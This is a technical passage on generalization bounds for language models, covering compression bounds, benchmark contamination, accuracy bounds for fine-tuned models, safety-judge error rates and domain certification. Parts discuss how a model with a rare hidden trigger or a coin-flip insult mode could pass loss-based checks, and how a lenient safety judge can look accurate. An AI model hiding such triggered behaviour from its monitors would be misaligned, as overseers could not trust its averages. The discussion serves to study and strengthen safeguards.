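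Someone with an existing model could use it as the teacher, but they would have to train the student that the bound applies to, whereas rounding works directly on finished weights. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the whole process, including training the teacher, takes 2.33 times as many operations as ordinary training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* estimates that the process typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the prequential method, because generating text is slow.

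### A code that nobody writes out

Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths of their codes without producing them. To find a suitable batch, the sender would need to generate about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates, or $2^{26{,}000}$ for the average batch in the example above. They instead drew each batch directly from the teacher and used the two models' probabilities to work out how many bits the sender would have needed to specify it.

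This is legitimate because a generalization bound requires only that a short code exists, not that anyone finds it. Drawing text directly from the teacher produces each possible student with the same probability as the full coding procedure would, so a guarantee that holds with high probability for one method also holds for the other. The real code might be longer than the calculated average if the random choices were unlucky, but for a model with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues estimate that the excess would be below 1% with 99% probability.

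Sending much shorter pieces of text would make it possible to write out a code. If the number of bits per token were constant throughout training and each piece had 200 tokens, choosing each piece would take about 10 bits and require about 1,000 candidates. By the formulas of Qiu and colleagues, encoding would take nearly 700 times as much computation as training, and the overhead on each piece would raise the code length to about 2.2 bits per parameter. Decoding would take about as much computation as ordinary training with either length of piece.

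### The loss curve as a rival guarantee

Qiu and colleagues argue that if the code had grown at least as fast as the number of parameters, scaling could have stopped producing gains, because the generalization gap would no longer shrink. This doesn't follow from the bound, which is only an upper limit on the gap. A code that uses 4 bits per parameter gives the same limit for all model sizes, but the true gap can still be close to zero.

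For a model that reads its corpus once, the loss curve gives a much tighter guarantee. The model at each step is fixed before it sees the next document, so its loss on that document is a fair test, and Azuma's inequality applies without a description-length term. With 8 million independent documents, a smoothing weight of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the population risk averaged over all steps is at most 0.01 bits per token above the average recorded loss. Over only the last tenth of training, when the model has nearly finished learning, the margin is about 0.03 bits per token.

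This guarantee covers the average of the models produced during training, or one picked at random, but not specifically the final model. It also requires the training run to score each document before learning from any part of it. A compression bound covers the final student and can still be informative after several passes through the same text.

But the bounds of Finzi and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues limit only the tokenwise risk. A smaller $C$ brings the tokenwise risk closer to the training loss, but doesn't affect how far the tokenwise risk may be from the loss on new documents. The guarantee from the loss curve does cover new documents, because it counts whole documents.

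## Which assumptions connect the corpus to the text a model will meet?

A document-level bound limits a model's expected loss on fresh documents from the text distribution, even if that distribution is unknown. The proof assumes only that some process produced the documents independently of one another. For OpenWebText, this process includes the people who wrote the pages, the Reddit users who linked to them and the filters that removed some pages.

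Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent documents even if they come from different distributions. If half the documents date from 2010 and half from 2018, the inequality bounds the average expected loss on new documents with the same mix of years.

In *Which distribution were you sampled from?* (2024), Höltgen and Williamson argue that no true distribution exists, and that what people call one depends on an unstated choice of population and period. They propose starting from a finite population instead and counting the ways to draw a sample from it. They prove that for the vast majority of draws, a model's error on the sample is close to its error on the remaining data. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), they add that talk of true distributions does harm in social settings.

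This leaves the mathematics of the bounds almost unchanged, but it draws attention to how people selected the corpus. Höltgen and Williamson cite a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that measures the effect of selection. Suppose a population has $N$ documents and a sample has $l$ of them. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a fixed model's loss across the population, and $\rho$ the correlation between a document's loss and whether it is in the sample. The difference between the average loss on the sample and on the population then has size

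$$|\rho|\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 bit per token, a random draw of 8 million pages from a population of 8 billion typically gives a correlation of about 0.00001 and a difference of 0.0004 bits. If Reddit users slightly preferred pages that are easy to predict, and the correlation were 0.01, the difference would be 0.32 bits. The corpus alone can't reveal this correlation, because it depends on pages that nobody collected.

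### Copies, shared sites and filters

Web pages are often copies of each other. *LLM360 K2* (2025) lists common causes, such as templates that appear millions of times, articles that several sites repost, and pages that a crawler visits more than once. Often only part of a document, such as a copyright notice or a quoted passage, is a copy (*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2026).

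Copies make the margin of a document-level bound too narrow. Suppose the corpus consists of independent clusters, and cluster $j$ contains $c_j$ identical documents. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the clusters replaces the number of documents $m$ with

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

A few large clusters of duplicates can greatly reduce $m_{\text{eff}}$. If a corpus of 8 million documents has 7 million unique pages and 100 pages with 10,000 copies each, $m_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 6,400, and the margin should be about 35 times as wide as the usual formula gives. *K2-V2* (2025) reports mass replication of this kind, in clusters of 1,000 or more documents.

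Pages from the same site can cause a similar problem because they share authors, topics and layout. For the compressed GPT-2 with a bound of 12.12 bits per token, the description length contributed roughly 1.36 bits to the margin. Suppose every site supplied 13 pages, and the loss on all the pages of a site could be unusually low together. That part of the margin would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{13}$ to 4.9 bits, and the bound would become vacuous. Real sites are more varied than this, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can rule it out. The original margin is valid if we treat the list of sites as fixed and assume only that the pages within each site are independent, but the bound then covers only new pages from those sites.

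Token-level bounds survive these forms of dependence, but copied pages add to the token count while hardly testing the model.

Duplicates also weaken held-out tests, because a model may simply recall a test document that has a copy in the training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish text from before 1918. After removing 418 near-duplicates from about 298,000 documents, its developers checked a sample of 2,944 documents intended for evaluation and found that 180 of them, about 6%, were still at least half contained in the training text. They moved these to the training side. If they had left them in and a model had recited them perfectly, a true loss of 4.35 bits per token on new text would have been measured as 4.09.

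Removing duplicates reduces the dependence but also changes the population. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps one document from each cluster, so a page with a thousand copies counts as much as a page with none. The pipeline also records the size of each cluster, so a developer could restore the original mix by weighting each page by its cluster size, but the formula for $m_{\text{eff}}$ would then apply again. Some developers deliberately keep some near-duplicates so that popular documents appear more often. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) notes that this builds a sampling decision into the preprocessing.

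A filter that judges each page separately, by a rule fixed in advance, keeps independent pages independent. Deduplication can make them dependent, because whether one page survives depends on which others are in the crawl. Even aggressive deduplication also leaves behind paraphrased templates and pages with much the same content, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026).

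In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues drew chunks at random from the finished dataset. This makes the draws independent, but the guarantee then covers only that dataset, including its duplicates. A bound on new web pages needs the dataset's pages themselves to be independent draws from the wider process that produced them, and sampling at random from the dataset can't make them so.

### Text written after the corpus

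Even if the documents are independent, the process that produces text can change after someone collects the corpus. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give a model's risk as an average over inputs and over the answers to each input, so a change in either can change the risk. People may write about new subjects, or a familiar context may have a new continuation, as "The president of the United States is" can after an election.

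The bound on tokenwise risk assumes that each token is redrawn from the process that generated the corpus. If the distribution of continuations changes, the bound may not hold, even for contexts in the corpus. Document-level bounds and held-out tests may not be reliable if either the contexts or their continuations change.

If we know how much has changed, we can adjust the bound. Suppose 95% of next year's documents come from the old process and 5% from something new. The earlier held-out calculation gave the ordinary GPT-2 a bound of 4.64 bits per token with a smoothing weight of 0.01. That amount of smoothing limits the loss on any token to 22.3 bits, so the expected loss next year is at most

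$$0.95\times 4.64 + 0.05\times 22.3 \approx 5.5$$

bits per token. But the 5% is itself a forecast, and the old corpus can't confirm it. Testing the model on recent text is more reliable, though that only covers changes up to the date of the test.

### A code fixed before the sample

Compression bounds also need a coding scheme that doesn't depend on the sample. If we could choose the scheme after training, we could give the trained model a one-bit code, and the penalty for fitting the sample would almost disappear. The model can depend on the sample, as long as the penalty includes the full length of the model's description.

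Separate data can shape the scheme, but *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) notes that if $m$ of $n$ examples help define the prior, only the other $n-m$ should count in the bound. One could therefore train a base model on half of OpenWebText, then train it further on the other half and count only the changes from the base model toward the bound's complexity term. The bound would use about 4 million documents instead of 8 million.

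A base model that someone else trained is a riskier reference point, because the sample may have been in its training data. If it was, the description of the update leaves out what the base model already learned from the sample.

### A contaminated benchmark

GSM8K is a public benchmark with 1,319 test questions in school mathematics. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests whether base models have memorized it and 19 other benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions word for word with their reference answers. Across all runs, it reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K this way.

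The model scored 91.2% on GSM8K. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this score doesn't give a valid bound on accuracy on new questions, because the model depends on the GSM8K questions. If they were a held-out sample, the inequality would give a margin of 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, and so an accuracy of at least 87.8% on new questions of the same kind.

Such a guarantee can be very wrong. In an extreme case, a lookup table that stores the answers to all 1,319 questions scores 100%. The same calculation would give a guaranteed accuracy of at least 96.6%, even though the table would get almost every new question wrong.

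A compression bound avoids this mistake if it charges for the table. At 10 bits per answer, the answers alone take 13,190 bits, and the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{13{,}190\times 0.693+3.0}{2\times 1{,}319}} \approx 1.86$$

or 186 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. But suppose the table is the free base model and fine-tuning changes nothing. The update then takes zero bits, the margin returns to 3.4 points, and the false guarantee comes back.

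ERNIE does more than repeat leaked answers. Its score falls to 17.2% if every leaked question counts as wrong, but that figure assumes it couldn't have solved any of them. The same numbers imply that it answered about 86% of the 263 remaining questions correctly. If those questions were unseen and typical, its accuracy on new questions would be at least 79%, with 95% confidence. However, the test for leaks only caught exact matches, ignoring case and spacing, so the model may have seen some of these questions too.

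Fresh questions are a better check. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, an older public benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but for none of those in a newly released benchmark.

Contamination is hard for developers to notice even in their own models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, were in a model's training data. The developers tracked the model's benchmark scores throughout the final stage of training, but the slow rise in scores looked like a real improvement.

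Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning bounds don't count the bits needed to describe the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. The data include public benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, so the guarantees require that the base model did not train on them. The results for Qwen2.5 give reason to doubt this, though they don't show that the newer model trained on the benchmarks. Counting the base model's description isn't practical. Even at one bit per parameter, it would take almost 9,000 bits for each of the 456,285 mathematics questions, while an informative bound allows only about three. It would be safer to use questions written after the base model's training data were collected.

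### Modelling text as a random process

Some researchers prove results about new contexts as well as new tokens by making stronger assumptions about how text arises. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* assumes independent sequences from a process with limited memory. The process doesn't have to resemble the language model. The bound divides the number of tokens by a quantity that grows with the mixing time, which is roughly how long the influence of earlier text lasts. If this quantity were 4,000, the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText would count as 2.25 million, which is less than the number of documents in the corpus.

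The bound also grows with the context length. For a context of 1,024 tokens and model scores between −10 and 10, the factor in front of the square root is about 41,000 nats, compared with about 13 for a smoothed model in the earlier bounds. In a refined version, this factor does not depend on context length, but the bound uses the mixing time of the whole context window instead.

*Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of topics. A process draws $K$ topics independently, then draws $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens for each topic. The paper's first theorem covers new sequences on the training topics, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{KNT}$. The second also covers new topics from the same topic distribution, which adds a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{KT_p}$, where $T_p$ is the length of the prompt.

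The distinction between new sequences and new topics is useful and matches the one between new pages and new sites. But the second rate seems too good. Suppose a model trains only on recipes and ignores its prompt. Longer prompts won't help it predict legal text, so they can't make up for a lack of topics. The theorems also assume that the true probability of a token is never more than a fixed multiple of the model's. Gong and colleagues justify this partly by taking the true probability of the next token to be close to 1, which it often isn't in ordinary text.

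Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, specify the process in more detail. Each document has a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", which makes words like "beer" more likely. The probability of the next token $w$ is

$$\Pr(w) \propto \exp\big(g\cdot\phi_1(w) + h\cdot\phi_2(w)\big)$$

Here $\phi_1(w)$ and $\phi_2(w)$ are lists of numbers that represent the token $w$. The function $g$ captures general patterns of language and is the same for every document, while $h$ depends on the document's hidden context. Both use only a fixed number of recent tokens, and both are smooth, so similar contexts lead to similar predictions.

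Kong and colleagues also assume independent documents and a transformer that minimizes the training loss exactly. They then bound its excess risk, which is how much worse it predicts the last token of a new document than someone who knows the true probabilities. Compression bounds cannot show that a model is close to the best possible predictor. Here, the excess risk is at most of the order of

$$\frac{V}{m} + m^{-\frac{2\beta_1}{2\beta_1+d_1r_1}} + T^{-\frac{2\beta_2}{2\beta_2+(d_2-1)r_2}} + V^{-\frac{2\beta_2}{d_2-1}}$$

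ignoring constants and logarithms. $V$ is the vocabulary size, $m$ is the number of documents and $T$ is their length. For $g$, $\beta_1$ measures smoothness, $r_1$ is the number of recent tokens and $d_1$ is the number of values that represent each token. The symbols with a 2 are the equivalents for $h$.

The terms correspond to learning the token representations, learning $g$ from all the documents, working out $h$ from the current document, and the limited number of distinct tokens. Without the smoothness assumption, a model with a vocabulary like GPT-2's would need billions of tokens from a single document to learn how that document's last two tokens affect the next.

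Even with smoothness, the second term can shrink very slowly. If $\beta_1 = 1$, $d_1 = 10$ and $r_1 = 5$, halving it takes about 67 million times as many documents. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no figure in bits for an actual model. Kong and colleagues say that their process is not meant to generate text. In real text, most tokens have almost no chance of coming next, but the limits they place on $g$ and $h$ rule out such extreme differences in probability.

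### From source text to prompts and attacks

All these results concern new text from the process that produced the corpus. Users' prompts come from a different distribution, with more questions and instructions than ordinary web pages. A bound for web pages applies to prompts only if we can limit how much the two distributions differ. If no document is more than $c$ times as likely among prompts as in the source, the expected loss on prompts is at most $c$ times the loss on the source. The bound for the ordinary GPT-2 is 4.64 bits, so $c = 4$ raises it to 18.6 bits, which is vacuous. The real value of $c$ is probably far higher, since a request such as "summarize this email" is common in prompts and rare on web pages.

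A sample of prompts closes this gap more effectively. Zhu and colleagues note that if a labelled sample from another distribution was not used to choose the model, the bound does not include the description length. With 10,000 independent prompts, the margin on an error rate is 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. This margin applies to new prompts from the same users in the same period. If a better model leads people to ask for different things, the developer needs a new sample.

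An attacker creates a further gap between the corpus and the text a model meets by choosing prompts after studying the model. A low average error doesn't rule out a successful attack, because the attacker needs only one prompt that works, however rare it is in ordinary use. For the smoothed GPT-2, the only limit on loss that holds for every input is 22.3 bits per token, which is higher than the loss from uniform guessing. A random sample of known attacks can bound the success rate of further attacks from the same source, but an attacker can switch to a different method.

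## What can such a bound certify about a model's behaviour?

Most of the bounds so far limit how badly a model predicts text that people wrote. Someone who uses a model to solve problems cares more about how often its answers are right. If a program can mark each answer right or wrong, the same mathematics can bound the success rate directly. The score is always 0 or 1, so the bound doesn't require prediction smoothing.

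### Bounds on solving problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way to train models to reason. The model attempts many problems, a program marks each answer, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to match RLVR-trained models, then computed bounds for those versions.

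The model picks its tokens at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model using the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the token's probability. The model outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, with logarithms of −0.36 and −1.20. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5, the totals are −0.16 and 0.30, so the model outputs "no". Over many draws, it outputs "yes" 70% of the time, as in ordinary sampling.

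Once we fix the random numbers, the answer depends only on the question and the model's weights. The random numbers don't depend on the model, so a union bound can cover every possible model with the same questions and the same random numbers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's expected accuracy $A(h)$ on new questions satisfies

$$A(h) \ge \hat A(h) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2m_0}} - \Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log 2+2\log C(h)+\log(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

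Here $m$ is the number of questions in the training set and $C(h)$ is the length of the model's code in bits. $\hat A(h)$ is the accuracy on $m_0 = 4{,}096$ of those questions, chosen at random, with $n = 64$ answers to each. The $1/\sqrt n$ part accounts for the random choice of tokens.

The trick isn't strictly necessary. If the model generates fresh answers after training, the randomness in those answers can't have influenced the training, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound its effect without a description-length term. For the mathematics model, this would cut that part of the margin from about 1.0 to 0.3 percentage points.

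The bound requires a very short code, so Zhu and colleagues encode only the change to the base model's weights. They make this change with TinyLoRA, which trains 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network. Rounding these 3,984 numbers to five levels gives a code of 3,426 to 7,987 bits. Because the code leaves out the base model's own weights, the guarantee holds only if the base model never trained on the questions.

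Such a small update is hard to train by RLVR, which provides only one reward per answer. Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher with a much larger update. The student, which has the small update, then generates its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Without a teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

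The table gives the margins that follow from the formula at 95% confidence.

| Domain | Questions | Code for the update (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These agree with the paper's finding that the bounds lie within 6 to 11 points of the students' measured accuracy. The bounds also exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so the training produced gains that carry over to new questions. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, because in three of the domains an answer counts only if it follows a particular format, which the base model may not use reliably.

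The bound certifies how often answers pass the marking program, which can differ from how often they are correct. Code can pass its tests and still contain a bug, and a database query can return the right result on one database and the wrong one on another.

A held-out test would have given a tighter guarantee here. Each stage of training used 12,800 questions (64 in each of 200 steps). Across the teacher, the student and the three learning rates that Zhu and colleagues tried, training used at most 76,800 of the 456,285 mathematics questions. A test on 10,000 of the remaining questions would have had a margin of 1.2 points instead of 10.9.

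### Bounds on prompts and safety judges

Developers can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by searching for a better instruction to put in front of each input. The instruction then replaces the model in the bound, and its description length comes from the probability that a language model assigns to its wording. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used this method to find instructions that help Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech in online comments.

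Telling the language model beforehand that the instruction would be about detecting hate speech made the instruction's code shorter. "Is this hate speech?" then takes about 25 bits. A much longer instruction, found by searching for accuracy alone, takes about 120 bits, and its bound was vacuous.

The best bound on the error rate was 46.8%, at 90% confidence, while the measured test error was 11.2%. Madras and colleagues say that this bound is probably too high to be useful, since tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%. But they had only 150 to 300 labelled comments. If a held-out test on 250 comments gave an error rate of 11.2%, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the true rate at 18%. Their bound also needs a small correction, because the search tested promising instructions on more comments, and the formula is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

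*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* applies compression bounds to judges, models that decide whether another model's responses are safe. It bounds a judge's error rate and its Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). A low Brier score means the judge's probabilities, as well as its yes-or-no decisions, are informative.

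One of the smallest updates in this work has a single two-bit number in each of 32 layers, or 64 bits in total. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would raise the total to 576 bits, but sharing one scale across all layers raises it to 80. With 10,000 labelled responses, sharing the scale would reduce the margin in the simple compression bound from about 14 percentage points to 6.

The guarantee applies to only one deployment. If the developer changes the monitored model, its system prompt or its method of choosing tokens, or if users start sending different prompts, someone has to recompute the bound with new data.

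Even without such changes, a low error rate may be weak evidence of safety. If one response in 100 is harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 1%. To certify that a judge catches harmful responses, a developer needs a separate bound on the judge's error rate for those responses.

### What an average can hide

The average loss of a language model can hide failures in the same way. Suppose a certain phrase makes a model fail on one prediction in a million, and each failure adds 15 nats to the loss. This is close to the 15.4 nats that a smoothing weight of 0.01 allows for GPT-2's vocabulary. The mean loss rises by

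$$\frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000015 \text{ nats per token}$$

A failure that adds 15 nats to the loss on one token in a million raises the average loss by 0.000015 nats per token. The certified gap in the example from Finzi and colleagues is 1.8 nats per token, which is 120,000 times as large. Failures of this size would have to affect 12% of all tokens to add 1.8 nats to the average.

Counting failures directly is more sensitive, but a finite sample still limits what we can conclude. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, the exact calculation for error counts gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 300,000 failures.

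To show that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, a developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure. The labels must also be reliable, because a marking program that misses a failure would record a success.

A compression bound is weaker still. Even if the student in mathematics had made no errors on its 456,285 questions, the sharper calculation for error counts would give a bound of about 1.2%, which allows 12 million failures in a billion queries. The methods that Wu and Hilton tested can estimate much rarer events, but they provide no proven bound and require an explicit input distribution.

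### Why low loss on human text doesn't ensure good output

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover only the tokenwise gap, and that bounding the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant than bounding its loss on natural text.

The difference can be extreme. NLL depends only on the probability that the model gives to the text people wrote. Suppose we change a good language model so that it tosses a coin after the first 100 tokens of a document. On heads, it continues normally, and on tails, it fills the rest of the document with insults.

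The changed model still gives any human document at least half the probability that the original did, so its loss on the whole document rises by at most 1 bit, or 0.001 bits per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. But if a user supplies a 100-token prompt, the model responds with insults half the time. If it did so 99% of the time, its loss would rise by at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits per document, still less than 0.007 bits per token. A short program can describe the modification, so the compression bound would hardly change either.

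A sufficiently low loss would limit this behaviour. Let $\kappa$ be the excess loss on a whole document in nats, meaning the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the text distribution. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that for any property a document might have,

$$\big|\Pr_{\text{model}}(\text{property}) - \Pr_{\text{human}}(\text{property})\big| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

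To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points, we need $\kappa \le 0.02$. For documents of 1,000 tokens, this is 0.00002 nats per token. A certified gap of 1.8 nats per token is 90,000 times as large. We also couldn't tell whether a model had reached this target, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of human text.

A model with the lowest possible loss on web text would write much like the people who wrote that text, because it has to predict even the insults, mistakes and descriptions of how to commit crimes that they sometimes write. Making a model more helpful or polite can therefore raise its loss on web text, and the chat versions of LLaMA2 did have higher losses than the base models.

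### Models that prove individual answers

Some guarantees apply to each answer rather than to an average. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a program designed by hand for one type of question. It may send the model further questions before it accepts or rejects the answer.

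The verifier must be sound. If $x$ is a question and $y$ is a wrong answer, then for every possible prover $P$,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after interacting with } P] \le s$$

where $s$ is a small number. This holds for every question, including one that an attacker chose, and for provers with unlimited computing power. It doesn't depend on how anyone trained the model.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 42 is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers 4 and −1, because

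$$4\times 12 - 1\times 42 = 6$$

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 12 and 42. Any common divisor of 12 and 42 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so none can be larger than 6. A wrong answer never passes, so $s = 0$.

They trained a network with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary version gave the right answer for 99.8% of pairs but offered no proof. A version that learned from examples of valid proofs proved its answer for 60.3% of pairs. Further training by reinforcement learning, with the verifier's decisions as rewards, raised this to 78.3%. The highest proof rate, 96.0%, came from training examples that included intermediate steps of the calculation, and that version gave the right answer for 98.6% of pairs.

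The 96.0% is an average over a chosen distribution of questions, so it needs a statistical guarantee. Amit and colleagues tested 1,000 new pairs, which gives a lower bound of about 92% at 95% confidence. A rare trigger could still stop the model from producing a valid proof, but it couldn't make the verifier accept a wrong answer, and the user would know the proof had failed.

This method needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a verifier proved sound. A text corpus supplies neither. It may contain millions of medical questions and replies but no rule for telling which replies are correct. In this work, each type of question also requires a separately trained model.

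The guarantee no longer holds when the verifier is another language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that such a verifier may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one when the subject is near the limit of its ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the verifier's decisions were hardly better than chance. Human verifiers also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between limiting false acceptances for every strategy a prover might use and limiting the average error over a distribution of tasks.

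Interactive proofs can also support claims about averages. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies how a model's owner could prove a statistical claim about the model. It notes that most work on verifiable machine learning instead proves that someone carried out a computation correctly. A proof of a statistical claim could help a customer who doesn't trust a developer's reported accuracy, but an average would still hide rare failures.

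### Limits on what a model will say

Domain certification limits the probability of particular responses for every possible prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses it to keep a specialized system on its subject. For example, a health service might not want its chatbot to give advice on tax fraud, even when a user phrases the request cleverly.

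Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model that trains only on text about the permitted subject. Let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $G(y)$ be the probability that the guide gives to $y$ without seeing the prompt. The main model proposes a response with $N$ tokens, and the system accepts it only if

$$L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$$

where $k$ is a number that the developer chooses. If the response fails this test, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then the system declines to answer.

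On each attempt, the system can return $y$ only if the main model proposes it, which happens with probability $L(y\mid x)$. If this probability is above the limit, the system always rejects $y$. With up to $T$ attempts, the chance of returning $y$ is therefore at most

$$T\cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit.

Suppose $k = 5$, $T = 1$ and the response has 20 tokens. If the response is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of $2^{-10}$, the limit is $2^{100}\times 2^{-200} = 2^{-100}$. If the response is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of $2^{-3}$, the limit is $2^{100}\times 2^{-60} = 2^{40}$. This is above 1, so the certificate doesn't restrict the response.

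Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. The forbidden examples were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography. Without a certificate, the Llama model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When they required a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every forbidden example, the score fell to 66.7%, because the system rejected some correct answers. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

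These limits apply to individual responses. If there are more than 100,000 forbidden responses and each has a limit of 10⁻⁵, the limits add up to more than 1, so the certificate doesn't rule out a system that always gives a forbidden response. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the total over all forbidden responses, and they certify a finite set of examples instead.

They also suggest that a limit of about 10⁻⁹ would suit a deployer who handles 10 requests per second and can accept one response from the forbidden set per year. At about 315 million requests a year, that limit is low enough for a single forbidden response. But if the set contained 10,000 responses that all reached the limit, the model could produce about 3,150 of them per year. In practice, many responses have much lower limits. When the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted examples, at least 95% of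 the forbidden examples had limits below 10⁻¹⁰.

An answer can also be on topic but wrong. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file a tax return but a bad answer to how often to shower. The guide takes only the answer as input, so it may accept it in both cases. It may also fail to distinguish good medical advice from similar sentences with the opposite meaning.

Domain certification requires the developer to decide which subjects to permit, train a guide on only those subjects, and supply examples of forbidden responses. A general web corpus covers almost every subject, so a guide trained on one would have little basis for rejecting a response on tax fraud. The developer also has to run the guide alongside the main model, and the certificate covers only the combined system.

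### Where a statistical bound is useful

Statistical bounds need only independent examples and a score with a finite range. A compression bound also needs a code fixed in advance, and can then show that a model's success does not come only from memorized answers.

The student model that Zhu and colleagues trained in mathematics, for example, was at least 9 percentage points more accurate than the base model, which corresponds to about 41,000 more correct answers across the training set. The update takes only 7,726 bits, or about 0.017 bits per question, so it is too small to list those answers. But the base model may already have memorized some of them, and the update may help it reproduce them.

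Qiu and colleagues find that their bounds for pretraining improve with model size. They interpret this as evidence that larger models reach a lower loss without retaining disproportionately more information from the data, which they would have to do if they relied on memorization. A model could still have memorized individual passages, because at one bit per parameter the code for a billion-parameter model takes 125 megabytes, which is enough to hold many copied pages.

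A bound can also certify average accuracy on a task if new questions come from the same source as the old ones, and the marking program and any tools keep working in the same way. In the database task, the model could send up to five exploratory queries before answering. The theorem covers this because the database always gives the same reply to the same query. It doesn't cover live tools that change between training and use.

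Certifying a model on a new subject requires a new test on that subject. Zhu and colleagues tested each student with labelled questions from the three domains it hadn't trained on. Nine of the twelve bounds were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student's bound on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while the database student's bound on mathematics was 4 points below.

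Comparing training methods takes more care, because a higher guaranteed accuracy doesn't imply a higher true accuracy. To show that one model is better than another, we need a lower bound on its accuracy that exceeds an upper bound on the other's. The comparison with the base model in mathematics meets this condition. If the base model had not seen the questions, its accuracy on 4,096 of them would be within about 2 points of its true accuracy, and the student's lower bound is at least 9 points higher.

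Madras and colleagues used the bound to guide their search for instructions. The instruction with the lowest bound had a test error of 11.2%, compared with 14.1% for the one they found by maximizing accuracy alone. This suggests that preferring short, natural instructions may reduce overfitting, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

Methods that use the same questions and produce codes of similar length have nearly equal margins, so their bounds rank them in almost the same order as their accuracy on the training questions does. When the code lengths differ a lot, the ranking can be misleading, as it was for the three ordinary GPT-2 models.
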